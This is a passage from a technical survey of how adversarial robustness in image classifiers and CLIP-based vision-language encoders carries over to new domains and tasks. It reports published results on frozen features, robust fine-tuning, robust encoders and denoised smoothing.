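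## Robust features reused on new data and new tasks

Training a new network on rewritten pictures can let non-robust features return. Reusing the robust network with its weights fixed prevents this, but its features may be less stable on unfamiliar pictures and may predict the new labels poorly. Experiments that change the pictures but keep the labels show how much stability the features lose.

### New pictures with the same labels

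Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on several kinds of picture and tested them on a kind missing from the training data. One dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. They trained on three of these domains, tested on the fourth, and averaged the results over the choices of test domain. Training combined ordinary pictures with PGD examples at a budget of 2/255, and they did not adjust the networks to the unseen domain. They also used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for tumour detection, training on images from four hospitals and testing on images from a fifth.

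| Dataset | Clean accuracy, seen domains | Robust accuracy, seen domains | Clean accuracy, unseen domain | Robust accuracy, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.83% | 76.00% | 75.29% | 56.69% |
| OfficeHome | 72.04% | 52.32% | 52.19% | 34.03% |
| VLCS | 79.70% | 58.76% | 69.15% | 47.12% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.62% | 52.85% | 27.53% | 3.96% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.31% | 83.33% | 91.41% | 61.04% |

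Robust accuracy here is accuracy under AutoAttack. Conventionally trained networks had at most 0.34% robust accuracy on the unseen domains, so nearly all the robustness in the last column came from adversarial training on other domains. Nobody trained a network adversarially on the unseen domains, so we don't know how close these results come to what that training would achieve.

On PACS, most of the fall in robust accuracy between the seen domains and the unseen one came from mistakes that the network made even without an attack. Of the pictures it classified correctly without an attack, 82% were still classified correctly under attack in the seen domains and 75% in the unseen one. On TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in different places, that share fell much further, from 74% to 14%. In the unseen hospital, robust accuracy fell by 22 points but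 clean accuracy by only four, so a hospital that checked only clean accuracy would have missed most of the loss.

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that networks that are more robust on the domains seen in training are also more robust on the unseen domain. This fairly describes their comparison of training methods, but not their results across datasets. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output, produced more robust networks than PGD training on both seen and unseen domains in all five datasets. At a budget of 4/255, the ranking carried over on three of the four datasets tested. However, the OfficeHome and TerraIncognita networks were about equally robust on the domains they had seen, yet one kept 34% robust accuracy on the unseen domain and the other 4%.

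### Does similarity predict how much survives?

If robustness depends on the domain, a measure of similarity between domains should predict the loss of robustness. Alhamoud and colleagues tried the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which runs two sets of images through a fixed network and measures how much the mean and spread of their features differ between the sets. They also tried R-FID, a version designed to be harder to distort with adversarial changes.

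For this test they used randomised smoothing, which provides a mathematical guarantee. The method adds random noise to a picture many times and returns the answer that the network gives most often. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$. Then no change with an ℓ2 size of up to

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

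can alter the smoothed answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. R is the certified radius. A related method gives a radius for geometric changes such as shifting or enlarging the picture.

Networks trained on the paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS had an average certified radius against shifts that was 0.1 larger on photographs than on the training domains, even though photographs were the domain furthest from the rest (FID 34.3, R-FID 87.7). For the other kinds of change they tested, the group found no relation between FID or R-FID and the loss of certified robustness.

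This is stronger evidence against FID as a predictor than against similarity. PACS has only four domains, and the averages cover only pictures that the network classified correctly. The networks also probably started from weights trained on ImageNet, as in the group's other experiments, so photographs were not really a new domain.

In a more controlled test, reported in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) froze the features of a robust CIFAR-100 network and trained linear probes on increasingly noisy or blurred versions of CIFAR-100. On the original pictures, the probe had 67.3% clean and 46.8% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell steadily as the noise or blur increased, to 40.9% with the strongest noise and 35.5% with the strongest zoom blur. Clean accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both cases, to 63.6%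 and 63.9%, but blur reduced robust accuracy about twice as much as noise did. A single measure of distance between domains may therefore be too crude, because some differences disturb robust features more than others.

### New labels on frozen features

A robust network is most useful to others if its features work on classes it was never trained on. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) first tested which part of a network makes it robust. They divided robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks into 17 blocks, reset the last few and retrained those on unaltered images. Robust accuracy held up when they retrained only the final layers, but dropped suddenly when they retrained more. The earlier layers evidently supplied features stable enough for an ordinary classifier to use and remain robust.

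The group then froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer on a different dataset, again without attacks. The share of the gap closed in the table is calculated with the robust accuracy of ordinary training set to zero, the value the group measured on both CIFAR datasets at 8/255.

| Source and target | Budget | Clean accuracy after transfer | Robust accuracy after transfer | Robust accuracy, target's own adversarial training | Share of gap closed |
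|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.05% | 17.70% | 45.84% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 41.59% | 11.63% | 22.76% | 51% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 53.11% | 43% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 29.54% | 51% |

Frozen features from conventional networks gave at most 0.05% robust accuracy on the same targets, although their clean accuracy was two to eleven points higher. So the robustness came from the robust source network. The robust accuracy figures come from 20-step PGD, and AutoAttack would probably give lower ones.

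In a further experiment that kept source and target as similar as possible, Shafahi and colleagues split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 at random into two halves and adversarially trained a network on one. With a new last layer for the same half, the network had 25.16% robust accuracy; with a last layer for the other half, it had 15.86%. Even within one dataset, robust accuracy was more than a third lower on the new classes, although some of the difference may arise because one half is harder. They noted that the average of the two results, 20.51%, is close to the 22.76% of a network adversarially trained on all of CIFAR-100. That comparison makes the transfer look better than it is, because choosing among 50 classes is easier than choosing among 100, and half of the average comes from the classes used to adversarially train the source network.

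Frozen features have a clearer advantage when the target task has few labelled images, because adversarial training needs a lot of data. With very few CIFAR-100 images per class, training a new layer on robust ImageNet features gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training on CIFAR-100 alone. It also outperformed adversarial fine-tuning of the same ImageNet network and took about a third of the training time. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning produced the more robust network.

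Replacing the single new layer with a deeper classifier did not make a conventional ImageNet network robust on CIFAR-100. Five extra hidden layers appeared to raise its robust accuracy from 0.00% to 6.61% under PGD. Shafahi and colleagues suspected gradient masking, because the deeper classifier fitted its training data perfectly and its loss had flattened out. An attack on the logits brought robust accuracy back to 0.00%. When the underlying features were robust, the extra layers did not reduce robustness under either attack.

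### How much depends on the source

How the source network is trained makes a large difference. Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, found that features trained against PGD transferred more easily from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 than those trained against the single-step FGSM attack. Nern and colleagues used a newer CIFAR-100 network from RobustBench and reported 42.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from frozen features, compared with Shafahi and colleagues' 17.70%. The clean accuracies were almost equal, at 70.9% and 72.05% respectively.

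Some of that difference is probably due to the attacks. Nern and colleagues report 46.8% on CIFAR-100 itself, which is higher than the 42.66% that the best network on RobustBench reaches under AutoAttack. This suggests that their PGD attack was fairly weak. Their results are more reliable for comparing targets than as absolute measurements.

*Evaluating the transferability of adversarial robustness to target domains* makes the broadest comparison of sources, combining 11 training procedures on the source with three retraining schemes on the target. The procedures included normal training, adversarial training, contrastive training (which teaches a network to give similar features to altered copies of one picture) and Lipschitz-constrained training (which limits how fast the network's output can change with its input). Robustness transferred across domains, but effectively only with techniques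 that make a network robust independently of its training data. The retraining scheme made little difference to the target's robustness.

Adversarial training penalises instability only around the source images, while a Lipschitz limit restricts how quickly the network's output can change around any input. This is the best support in these experiments for the idea that robustness can belong to a network's features and not only to its performance on one dataset. It is not enough to establish the strong claim, because a feature that changes slowly everywhere still has to be useful for the new labels.

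### Keeping robustness during fine-tuning

Frozen features limit clean accuracy, so practitioners usually fine-tune the whole network. Without some restraint, this destroys most of the robustness. Shafahi and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that keeps the features close to those of the robust source:

$$\min_{w,\theta}\ \ell(z(x,\theta),y,w) + \lambda\,\lVert z(x,\theta) - z_0(x)\rVert_2$$

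Here z(x,θ) stands for the features during fine-tuning, z₀(x) for the source's original features, and w for the new last layer. Training started with only the last layer, so that its initially random weights would not disrupt the features, and then continued with all the layers together.

With CIFAR-100 as the source and CIFAR-10 as the target, a negligible λ of 0.0000001 gave 89.07% clean and 0.61% robust accuracy. Raising λ to 0.005 gave 79.35% clean and 17.61% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy was seven points higher than with frozen features, with practically no loss of robustness. Larger values moved the network back towards the frozen result. The penalty thus reduces the loss of clean accuracy in the transfer, but the share of the gap closed stays at about 38%.

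Nern and colleagues compared linear probes, full fine-tuning, and a linear probe followed by fine-tuning, all on unaltered images. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Source and budget | Target | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40.0% | 95.0% / 36.0% |
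| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0.0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing, and Intel Image contains photographs of landscapes and streets. With the CIFAR-100 source, fine-tuning always reduced robust accuracy. With the ImageNet source, fine-tuning often increased robust accuracy, because the frozen features were already so unstable on the small images that there was little robustness to lose. It is hard to tell how much of that increase is due to transfer, because a conventional network can also keep some accuracy under attack at a budget of 1/255, and the comparison did not include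 a conventionally trained source to measure how much.

### A limit on the loss under attack

Nern and colleagues also proved that stable features limit how much an attack can hurt a linear classifier built on them, regardless of the labels. Suppose a frozen network maps a picture x to features g(x), and a new last layer with weight matrix W maps those to logits Wg(x). An attacker adds a permitted change δ to x. They trace how δ changes the features and then the logits.

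The attack moves the features by g(x+δ) − g(x), and the logit for class i by $W_i$ times that amount, where $W_i$ is the row of W belonging to the class. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no logit moves by more than

$$\max_i \lVert W_i\rVert_2 \cdot \lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x)\rVert_2$$

The cross-entropy loss for label y equals the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits, minus the logit of y. If no logit moves by more than t, each of these two parts moves by at most t, so the loss rises by at most 2t. Taking the worst change for each of n pictures and averaging gives

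$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\max_{\delta}\ell(x_k+\delta,y_k) - \ell(x_k,y_k)\right] \le 2\,\max_i\lVert W_i\rVert_2\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{\delta}\lVert g(x_k+\delta)-g(x_k)\rVert_2$$

Nern and colleagues call the average on the right the adversarial sensitivity score. It doesn't depend on labels, so a researcher can calculate it from unlabelled pictures before choosing the new classes. Extending the bound to the whole distribution of pictures adds an error term that shrinks as n grows. For other losses, the factor 2 becomes the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the logits.

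The same reasoning gives a test for a single picture. An attack can change the answer from y to another class j only if it closes the gap between their logits, which the bound on feature movement limits. The answer is therefore safe if

$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2 < \min_{j\ne y}\frac{f(x)_y - f(x)_j}{\lVert W_y - W_j\rVert_2}$$

for every permitted δ, where f(x) stands for the logits. With the CIFAR-100 features, 13.4% of CIFAR-10 test pictures passed this test, and all of them withstood the attack. Since 42.2% of the pictures were actually robust, the test is sufficient but far from necessary. Nor was it a certificate in practice, because the group used PGD to search for the largest feature movement and PGD can miss it.

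### Why stable features do not guarantee accuracy

The bound limits only how much an attack can increase the loss, which may already be high without an attack. For instance, a constant g has a sensitivity score of zero but gives the classifier no information about the label. In the two-coordinate example, when the label is the sign of x₂, the best linear classifier on the sign of x₁ has a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) with or without an attack.

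The bound was also very loose in the group's own experiments. For the CIFAR-100 features on CIFAR-10, the sensitivity score was 0.98 and the largest row of W had length 4.4, so the bound allowed the loss to rise by 8.6, but it rose by only 0.74. A classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so the bound would have held even if the attack had left the classifier much worse than guessing.

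The labels still matter, because W depends on them. If the features separate the new classes poorly, the last layer may need large weights, which amplify any change the attacker causes in the features. Penalising large weights on CIFAR-10 reduced the largest row of W from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46. Sensitivity scores from different networks are not comparable, because the effect of a change in the features also depends on W. Dividing every feature by 1,000 and multiplying W by 1,000 would shrink the score a thousandfold without changing any prediction.

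Within one network, however, a high sensitivity score is a useful warning that robustness may not carry over to a new dataset. At a budget of 1/255, the robust ImageNet network's features had a sensitivity of 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Robust accuracy on the new datasets fell as sensitivity rose, from 85.3% on Intel Image to 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Fashion-MNIST. The bound covers every possible labelling of a set of pictures, but it relies on the features being stable on those pictures, and that stability varies enormously between datasets.

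Picture size alone can make a large difference to robust accuracy. Nern and colleagues normally enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 256 pixels across to suit the ImageNet network. When they enlarged them to only 128 pixels, robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. The larger size may have both made the pictures less like ImageNet's and strengthened the attack, since an attacker who works on the enlarged picture can alter every pixel that replaced an original one.

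Guaranteeing good performance on a new task requires stronger assumptions about how the tasks are related. *Adversarially Robust Multitask Representation Learning* proves bounds on the target's excess loss under attack when a linear classifier on one shared set of features suits both the source tasks and the target. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) assumes that the same matrix turns a few hidden causes into the inputs of both tasks. Adversarial training can then make each unit of the network respond to a single cause, and a classifier trained on these units without attacks inherits their robustness. Both results are versions of the weak claim because they assume that the source and target are similar.

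### Non-robust features carry over too

Most pretrained networks are not robust, and fine-tuning can preserve their weaknesses as well as their strengths. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) compared networks fine-tuned from a conventional ImageNet network with networks trained from scratch on seven target datasets. Neither group was trained adversarially. The attacks were limited to tiny ℓ∞ perturbations, apparently at most half a step on the 0-to-255 colour scale.

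| Target | From scratch, PGD | Fine-tuned, PGD | From scratch, AutoAttack | Fine-tuned, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.33% | 1.34% | 18.61% | 0.41% |
| Alphabet (printed letters) | 99.92% | 2.90% | 99.69% | 0.00% |
| Pets | 40.23% | 15.70% | 5.61% | 1.04% |
| NICO | 53.45% | 28.33% | 13.06% | 5.57% |
| Flowers | 55.96% | 27.86% | 3.48% | 11.35% |
| Cars | 53.61% | 18.57% | 3.46% | 2.46% |
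| Food | 28.24% | 22.30% | 2.45% | 0.20% |

Under PGD, pretraining lowered robust accuracy on every dataset, but much of that difference disappeared under AutoAttack. On Flowers, the robust accuracy of the network trained from scratch fell from 55.96% under PGD to 3.48% under AutoAttack, a drop consistent with gradient masking, and the pretrained network was more robust under AutoAttack. The drop in robust accuracy from pretraining is large and convincing only on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, which had enough target data that pretraining barely improved clean accuracy.

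Universal perturbations, which are fixed changes applied to any input, provide better evidence that the weaknesses were inherited. Zhang and colleagues made them for the original ImageNet network and applied them to the others. The perturbations sharply reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but hardly affected those trained from scratch on the same data. Perturbations made for the fine-tuned Alphabet network also worked on it from the start of fine-tuning, before it could have learned much from the letters.

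Zhang and colleagues found that the further a target dataset was from ImageNet, the larger the share of correct answers that fine-tuned networks lost under attack. They measured distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average features of two datasets, using features from the ImageNet network itself. At distances above 1.0, the fine-tuned networks lost nearly all their correct answers. The trend rests on seven datasets and the PGD results. This measure may have done better than FID because it compares the pictures as the transferred network represents them. Consistent with the trend, attacks on pictures of letters changed the ImageNet network's features about eleven times as steeply as those of a network trained on letters.

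### Adversarial fine-tuning from a non-robust network

*Robust fine-tuning* means taking a pretrained network and training it adversarially on the target. Several groups concluded that this works only if the pretrained network is itself robust. Hua and colleagues (2024), for example, proposed training the new last layer on adversarial examples before fine-tuning the whole network, so that fine-tuning starts from a robust classifier. According to *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025), this initialisation failed dramatically when the pretrained features were not robust.

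Ngnawé and colleagues show that part of the problem is training against full-strength attacks from the beginning. They fine-tuned six non-robust networks this way on five small datasets for 50 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. The networks took a long time to start learning the new task, whereas an ordinary fine-tuned network improves from the first epoch. At an attack strength of 4/255, validation accuracy first passed 5% around epoch 10 on Caltech (everyday objects), around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Longer delays went with worse final networks.

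Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, changes the attacker's budget during training. In epoch t the budget is α(t) times its final value, where

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, the network trains without attacks for about the first quarter of the run, against gradually stronger attacks for the next half, and against attacks at the full budget for the last quarter. The gradual rise is needed because accuracy usually collapsed and did not recover when the group switched directly from no attacks to the full budget.

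The results for one architecture, ConvNeXt, show how much the schedule achieves and how much a robust source adds beyond that. The perturbation budget is 4/255, and each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under a ten-step attack.

| Starting network | Attack during fine-tuning | Aircraft | Caltech | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Fixed | 7.6% / 4.5% | 83.3% / 61.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% |
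| Conventional | Scheduled | 78.4% / 38.0% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
| Robust | Fixed | 78.3% / 62.0% | 85.2% / 67.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
| Conventional, pretrained with CLIP | Scheduled | 81.7% / 50.7% | 81.2% / 52.7% | 90.9% / 74.1% |

Scheduling closed the gap in clean accuracy between conventional and robust starting networks. On Aircraft, their clean accuracy was then almost identical, but the robust start still gave 24 points higher robust accuracy. This is stronger evidence of robustness transfer than most experiments with frozen features provide, because both networks were adversarially trained on the target dataset and had similar clean accuracy. It is not conclusive, since the starting networks may have differed in more than their robustness.

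The last row gives mixed evidence for robust pretraining. CLIP trains a network to match pictures with their captions. Its conventional version had no adversarial training before fine-tuning, yet it ended up more robust than the robust ConvNeXt on Cars, though less robust on Aircraft and Caltech. Good general features can sometimes make up for the lack of robust ones, but Ngnawé and colleagues leave open which properties of pretraining matter.

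Scheduling also has costs. At 4/255, a fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30 combinations of network and dataset. At 8/255 it did so in only two, mostly because fixed training had failed altogether. The group's claim of a consistent improvement refers to *expected robustness*, the average accuracy as the attacker's budget runs from zero to its maximum:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon}\mathrm{Acc}(e)\,de$$

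Scheduling improved this average in all 30 combinations at both budgets. Because the average includes accuracy under weak attacks and on clean inputs, a large gain in clean accuracy can raise it even when robust accuracy at the full budget falls. Higher clean accuracy could also explain other reports of successful transfer. *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness* attributes the gains it found on 12 target tasks to higher clean accuracy rather than to a direct transfer of robustness.

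Starting from a pretrained network can also speed up adversarial training, because single-step FGSM is much more stable in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) replaced PGD with FGSM during fine-tuning, which cut training time to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by an average of only 0.39 points at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. However, high robustness on the target task still required adversarial examples from that task.

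### Whether robust networks transfer better without an attacker

Other studies have measured clean accuracy after transfer. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained classifiers on frozen ImageNet features for 12 target datasets and found that features from robust networks gave higher clean accuracy than those from conventional networks. This was surprising because robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet itself. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, found a similar advantage after fine-tuning, especially with few training images and few epochs. They suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely more on shapes than textures, and that shapes are more useful on other datasets.

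These results do not show that robustness transfers, because a network can benefit from a robust source and still have little robustness itself. Nern and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, fine-tuned from a robust source, had 94.2% clean accuracy but only 3.9% robust accuracy. It is also common for robustness to transfer while clean accuracy falls, as happened every time in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments.

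The advantage in clean accuracy is not universal. Alhamoud and colleagues found none when the network could not train on the target domain. On PACS, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on the unseen domain from 80.24% to 75.29%. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned robust and conventional ImageNet networks on their seven datasets and found lower clean accuracy with the robust source on five. On Cars, clean accuracy was 61.87% with the robust source and 81.25% with the conventional one. The strength of the adversarial training may explain some of this disagreement. Salman and colleagues tuned the perturbation budget used in training, whereas Shafahi and colleagues used budgets large enough to make the source robust to standard attacks.

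One reply to Salman and colleagues is that the benefit comes from regularisation, meaning any constraint that stops a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. Adversarial training is such a constraint because it keeps the network's output from changing sharply around each training picture. Other constraints could have the same effect on clean accuracy without making the network robust, in which case robustness would be a by-product of adversarial training and not the cause of the benefit. This account fits the advantage that Utrera and colleagues found with small target datasets. It also fits the loss of clean accuracy at larger budgets, since too much regularisation removes useful features. It is compatible with the shape-based explanation too, because the discarded details may well be textures. Researchers would have to compare robust source networks with non-robust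 ones that have had equally strong regularisation of another kind to tell the explanations apart.

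## Robust encoders and input cleaners attached to other models

Reusing a robust network's features normally requires training at least a new last layer on them. A stricter test of portability is to attach a robust part to a model built without it and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The part can replace the model's image encoder, which turns a picture into features, or clean each picture before the model receives it.

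### Robust image encoders in vision-language models

Many models that answer questions about pictures get their image features from CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder, which map pictures and texts into one space so that a picture is near texts that describe it. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's features with those of texts such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat", and picks the text with the highest cosine similarity (the smallest angle). LLaVA, a vision-language model, passes CLIP's image features through a projection layer to a language model, which writes the answer. OpenFlamingo connects the same encoder to a different language model.

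An attacker who alters only the image can affect the language model only through the encoder's features. If the attack left those features unchanged, it would not affect any language model attached to the encoder.

The first method for making CLIP's encoder robust, TeCoA, trains it adversarially to match ImageNet pictures with the names of their classes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two problems with using the result in other models. The training considers only ImageNet's class names, so it can distort the features of everything else. It also ignores the length of the feature vector, because cosine similarity depends only on direction, whereas LLaVA's language model uses the length too. Their alternative, FARE, minimises

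$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original encoder and z an altered version of the picture x. The new encoder thus learns to give every altered picture the features that the original encoder gave the clean one. Since z may equal x, a low loss also keeps the features of clean pictures close to what the language model expects. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that moving a picture's features by a distance d changes their cosine similarity to any text by at most 2d divided by the length of the original features. This covers classes that nobody considered during training, but only for pictures on which the loss is small.

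FARE needs no labels, and its two passes through ImageNet took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues then put the new encoder into both vision-language models without changing the projection layers or language models. For the results in the table, the robust encoders' training and the attacks both used a budget of 4/255. The table shows CIDEr scores for captions and percentage accuracy for answers to questions. CIDEr measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100.

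| Model | Encoder | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, attacked | VQAv2 questions, clean | VQAv2 questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA | TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| LLaVA | FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP | 79.7 | 1.1 | 48.5 | 0.0 |
| OpenFlamingo | TeCoA | 66.9 | 21.6 | 44.8 | 21.3 |
| OpenFlamingo | FARE | 74.1 | 22.8 | 46.1 | 21.0 |

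The same encoder made both models much more robust, although their language models had never received its features. FARE's main advantage over TeCoA was on clean pictures. Attacks designed to make LLaVA write a particular sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks, succeeded on all 150 combinations of sentence and picture with the original encoder and on none with either robust encoder in the table.

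The robustness of the FARE encoder depended heavily on the type of image. Schlarmann and colleagues tested it as a classifier on 13 datasets that it had not been trained on. Under attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 4/255, its average accuracy was 32.4%, compared with 0.0% for CLIP, but the results ranged from 74.4% on STL-10, which shows everyday animals and vehicles, to 12.7% on Cars and 2.6% on aircraft models. Some of that spread arises because car and aircraft models are hard to tell apart. On satellite photographs, however, accuracy without an attack fell from 62.6% for CLIP to 18.3% for FARE, so the adversarial training had damaged the features themselves. On PCAM, a test of detecting tumours in tissue images, FARE's accuracy was about 50% with or without an attack, no better than giving the same answer for every image.

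### The 2026 evaluation

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue that keeping an encoder close to CLIP's original features limits how robust it can become. They tested LLaVA with encoders from the AdvXL family, which had been adversarially trained on very large web collections of images and captions. These encoders produce different features from CLIP's, so the group had to train LLaVA's projection layer and language model to use them, which they did without adversarial examples.

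The table gives averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets. The attack had a budget of 8/255 and tried several correct captions or answers as labels.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.33 | 7.26 | 36.60% | 10.12% |
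| Sim-CLIP, also kept close to CLIP | 85.63 | 11.18 | 46.37% | 13.12% |
| FARE | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54% | 14.19% |
| AdvXL-G, further trained on ImageNet | 85.71 | 34.39 | 45.81% | 22.40% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, web data only | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86% | 25.92% |

FARE scored 38.98 on captioning against a simpler attack with the same budget, three times its score in the table, so results from different evaluations are hard to compare. The encoders alone may not explain the gap between FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L. Malik and colleagues call FARE a plug-in part but describe the whole comparison as standard LLaVA training, so it is unclear whether FARE's language model was also retrained.

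Malik and colleagues also tried training the projection layer and language model on adversarial examples. With the original CLIP encoder, this cut the captioning score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under attack near zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised the score under attack only from 41.6 to 43.5, and that score fell to 35.1 when they trained the encoder as well. Nearly all of LLaVA's robustness therefore came from the encoder.

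The group concludes that adversarial training on captioned images matters more than scale. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16's poor result is weak evidence for this, because that network is smaller and learned from far less data. The comparison between the two AdvXL encoders is more convincing, because the larger one, which had extra adversarial training on ImageNet's labels, was less robust inside LLaVA.

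### Denoised smoothing

An encoder has to produce features that the rest of the model can use. A cleaner returns an ordinary picture, so in principle it can go in front of any classifier. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, designed one that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It builds on randomised smoothing, the method behind the certified radii on PACS. Conventional classifiers cope badly with the noise that smoothing adds, so the group put a denoiser in front:

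1. Make many copies of the picture x and add random Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run every copy through the denoiser D.
3. Give the results to the fixed classifier f and count its answers.
4. Return the most frequent answer, and calculate the certified radius from how often it and the runner-up occur.

The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\left[f(D(x+\delta))=c\right],\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

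If σ is 0.25 and the two leading answers have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the certified radius is 0.32. The defender estimates these probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, at a level the defender chooses. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, so it doesn't need to recognise attacks.

The guarantee applies to the denoiser and classifier together. It concerns only stability, and a denoiser could achieve that by turning every input into the same grey square. Salman and colleagues therefore trained denoisers in two ways. One minimises the squared difference between the denoised picture and the clean picture. The other, the stability objective, trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives both pictures the same label.

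The stability objective needs gradients from the classifier, which an outside user of a commercial service does not have, so for that case the group trained the denoiser using other classifiers as stand-ins. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of pictures classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The last column shows the share of the gap closed, but with a classifier trained on noisy pictures replacing the adversarially trained one.

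| Dataset | Method | Certified accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No denoiser | 3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoiser trained with stand-ins | 20% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoiser trained with the classifier itself | 41% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classifier trained on noisy pictures | 45% | 100% |
| ImageNet | No denoiser | 4% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Denoiser trained with stand-ins | 31% | 56% |
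| ImageNet | Denoiser trained with the classifier itself | 33% | 60% |
| ImageNet | Classifier trained on noisy pictures | 52% | 100% |

On ImageNet, a denoiser trained with stand-in classifiers did almost as well as one trained with the classifier it had to protect. The stand-ins were smaller versions of the same architecture, which made the test easier. Salman and colleagues also placed denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing what networks the services used. The denoisers increased certified accuracy on all four. The test used only 100 pictures, all from ImageNet, the dataset used to train the denoisers, so it did not show whether they would work on other kinds of images.

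Later work replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise from them. This gave much better results, but the cleaned pictures still differ from real ones. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show where the difference comes from. If ε is the noise that was added, in units of σ, and ε̃ is the model's estimate of it, a single denoising step returns

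$$x+\sigma(\epsilon-\tilde{\epsilon})$$

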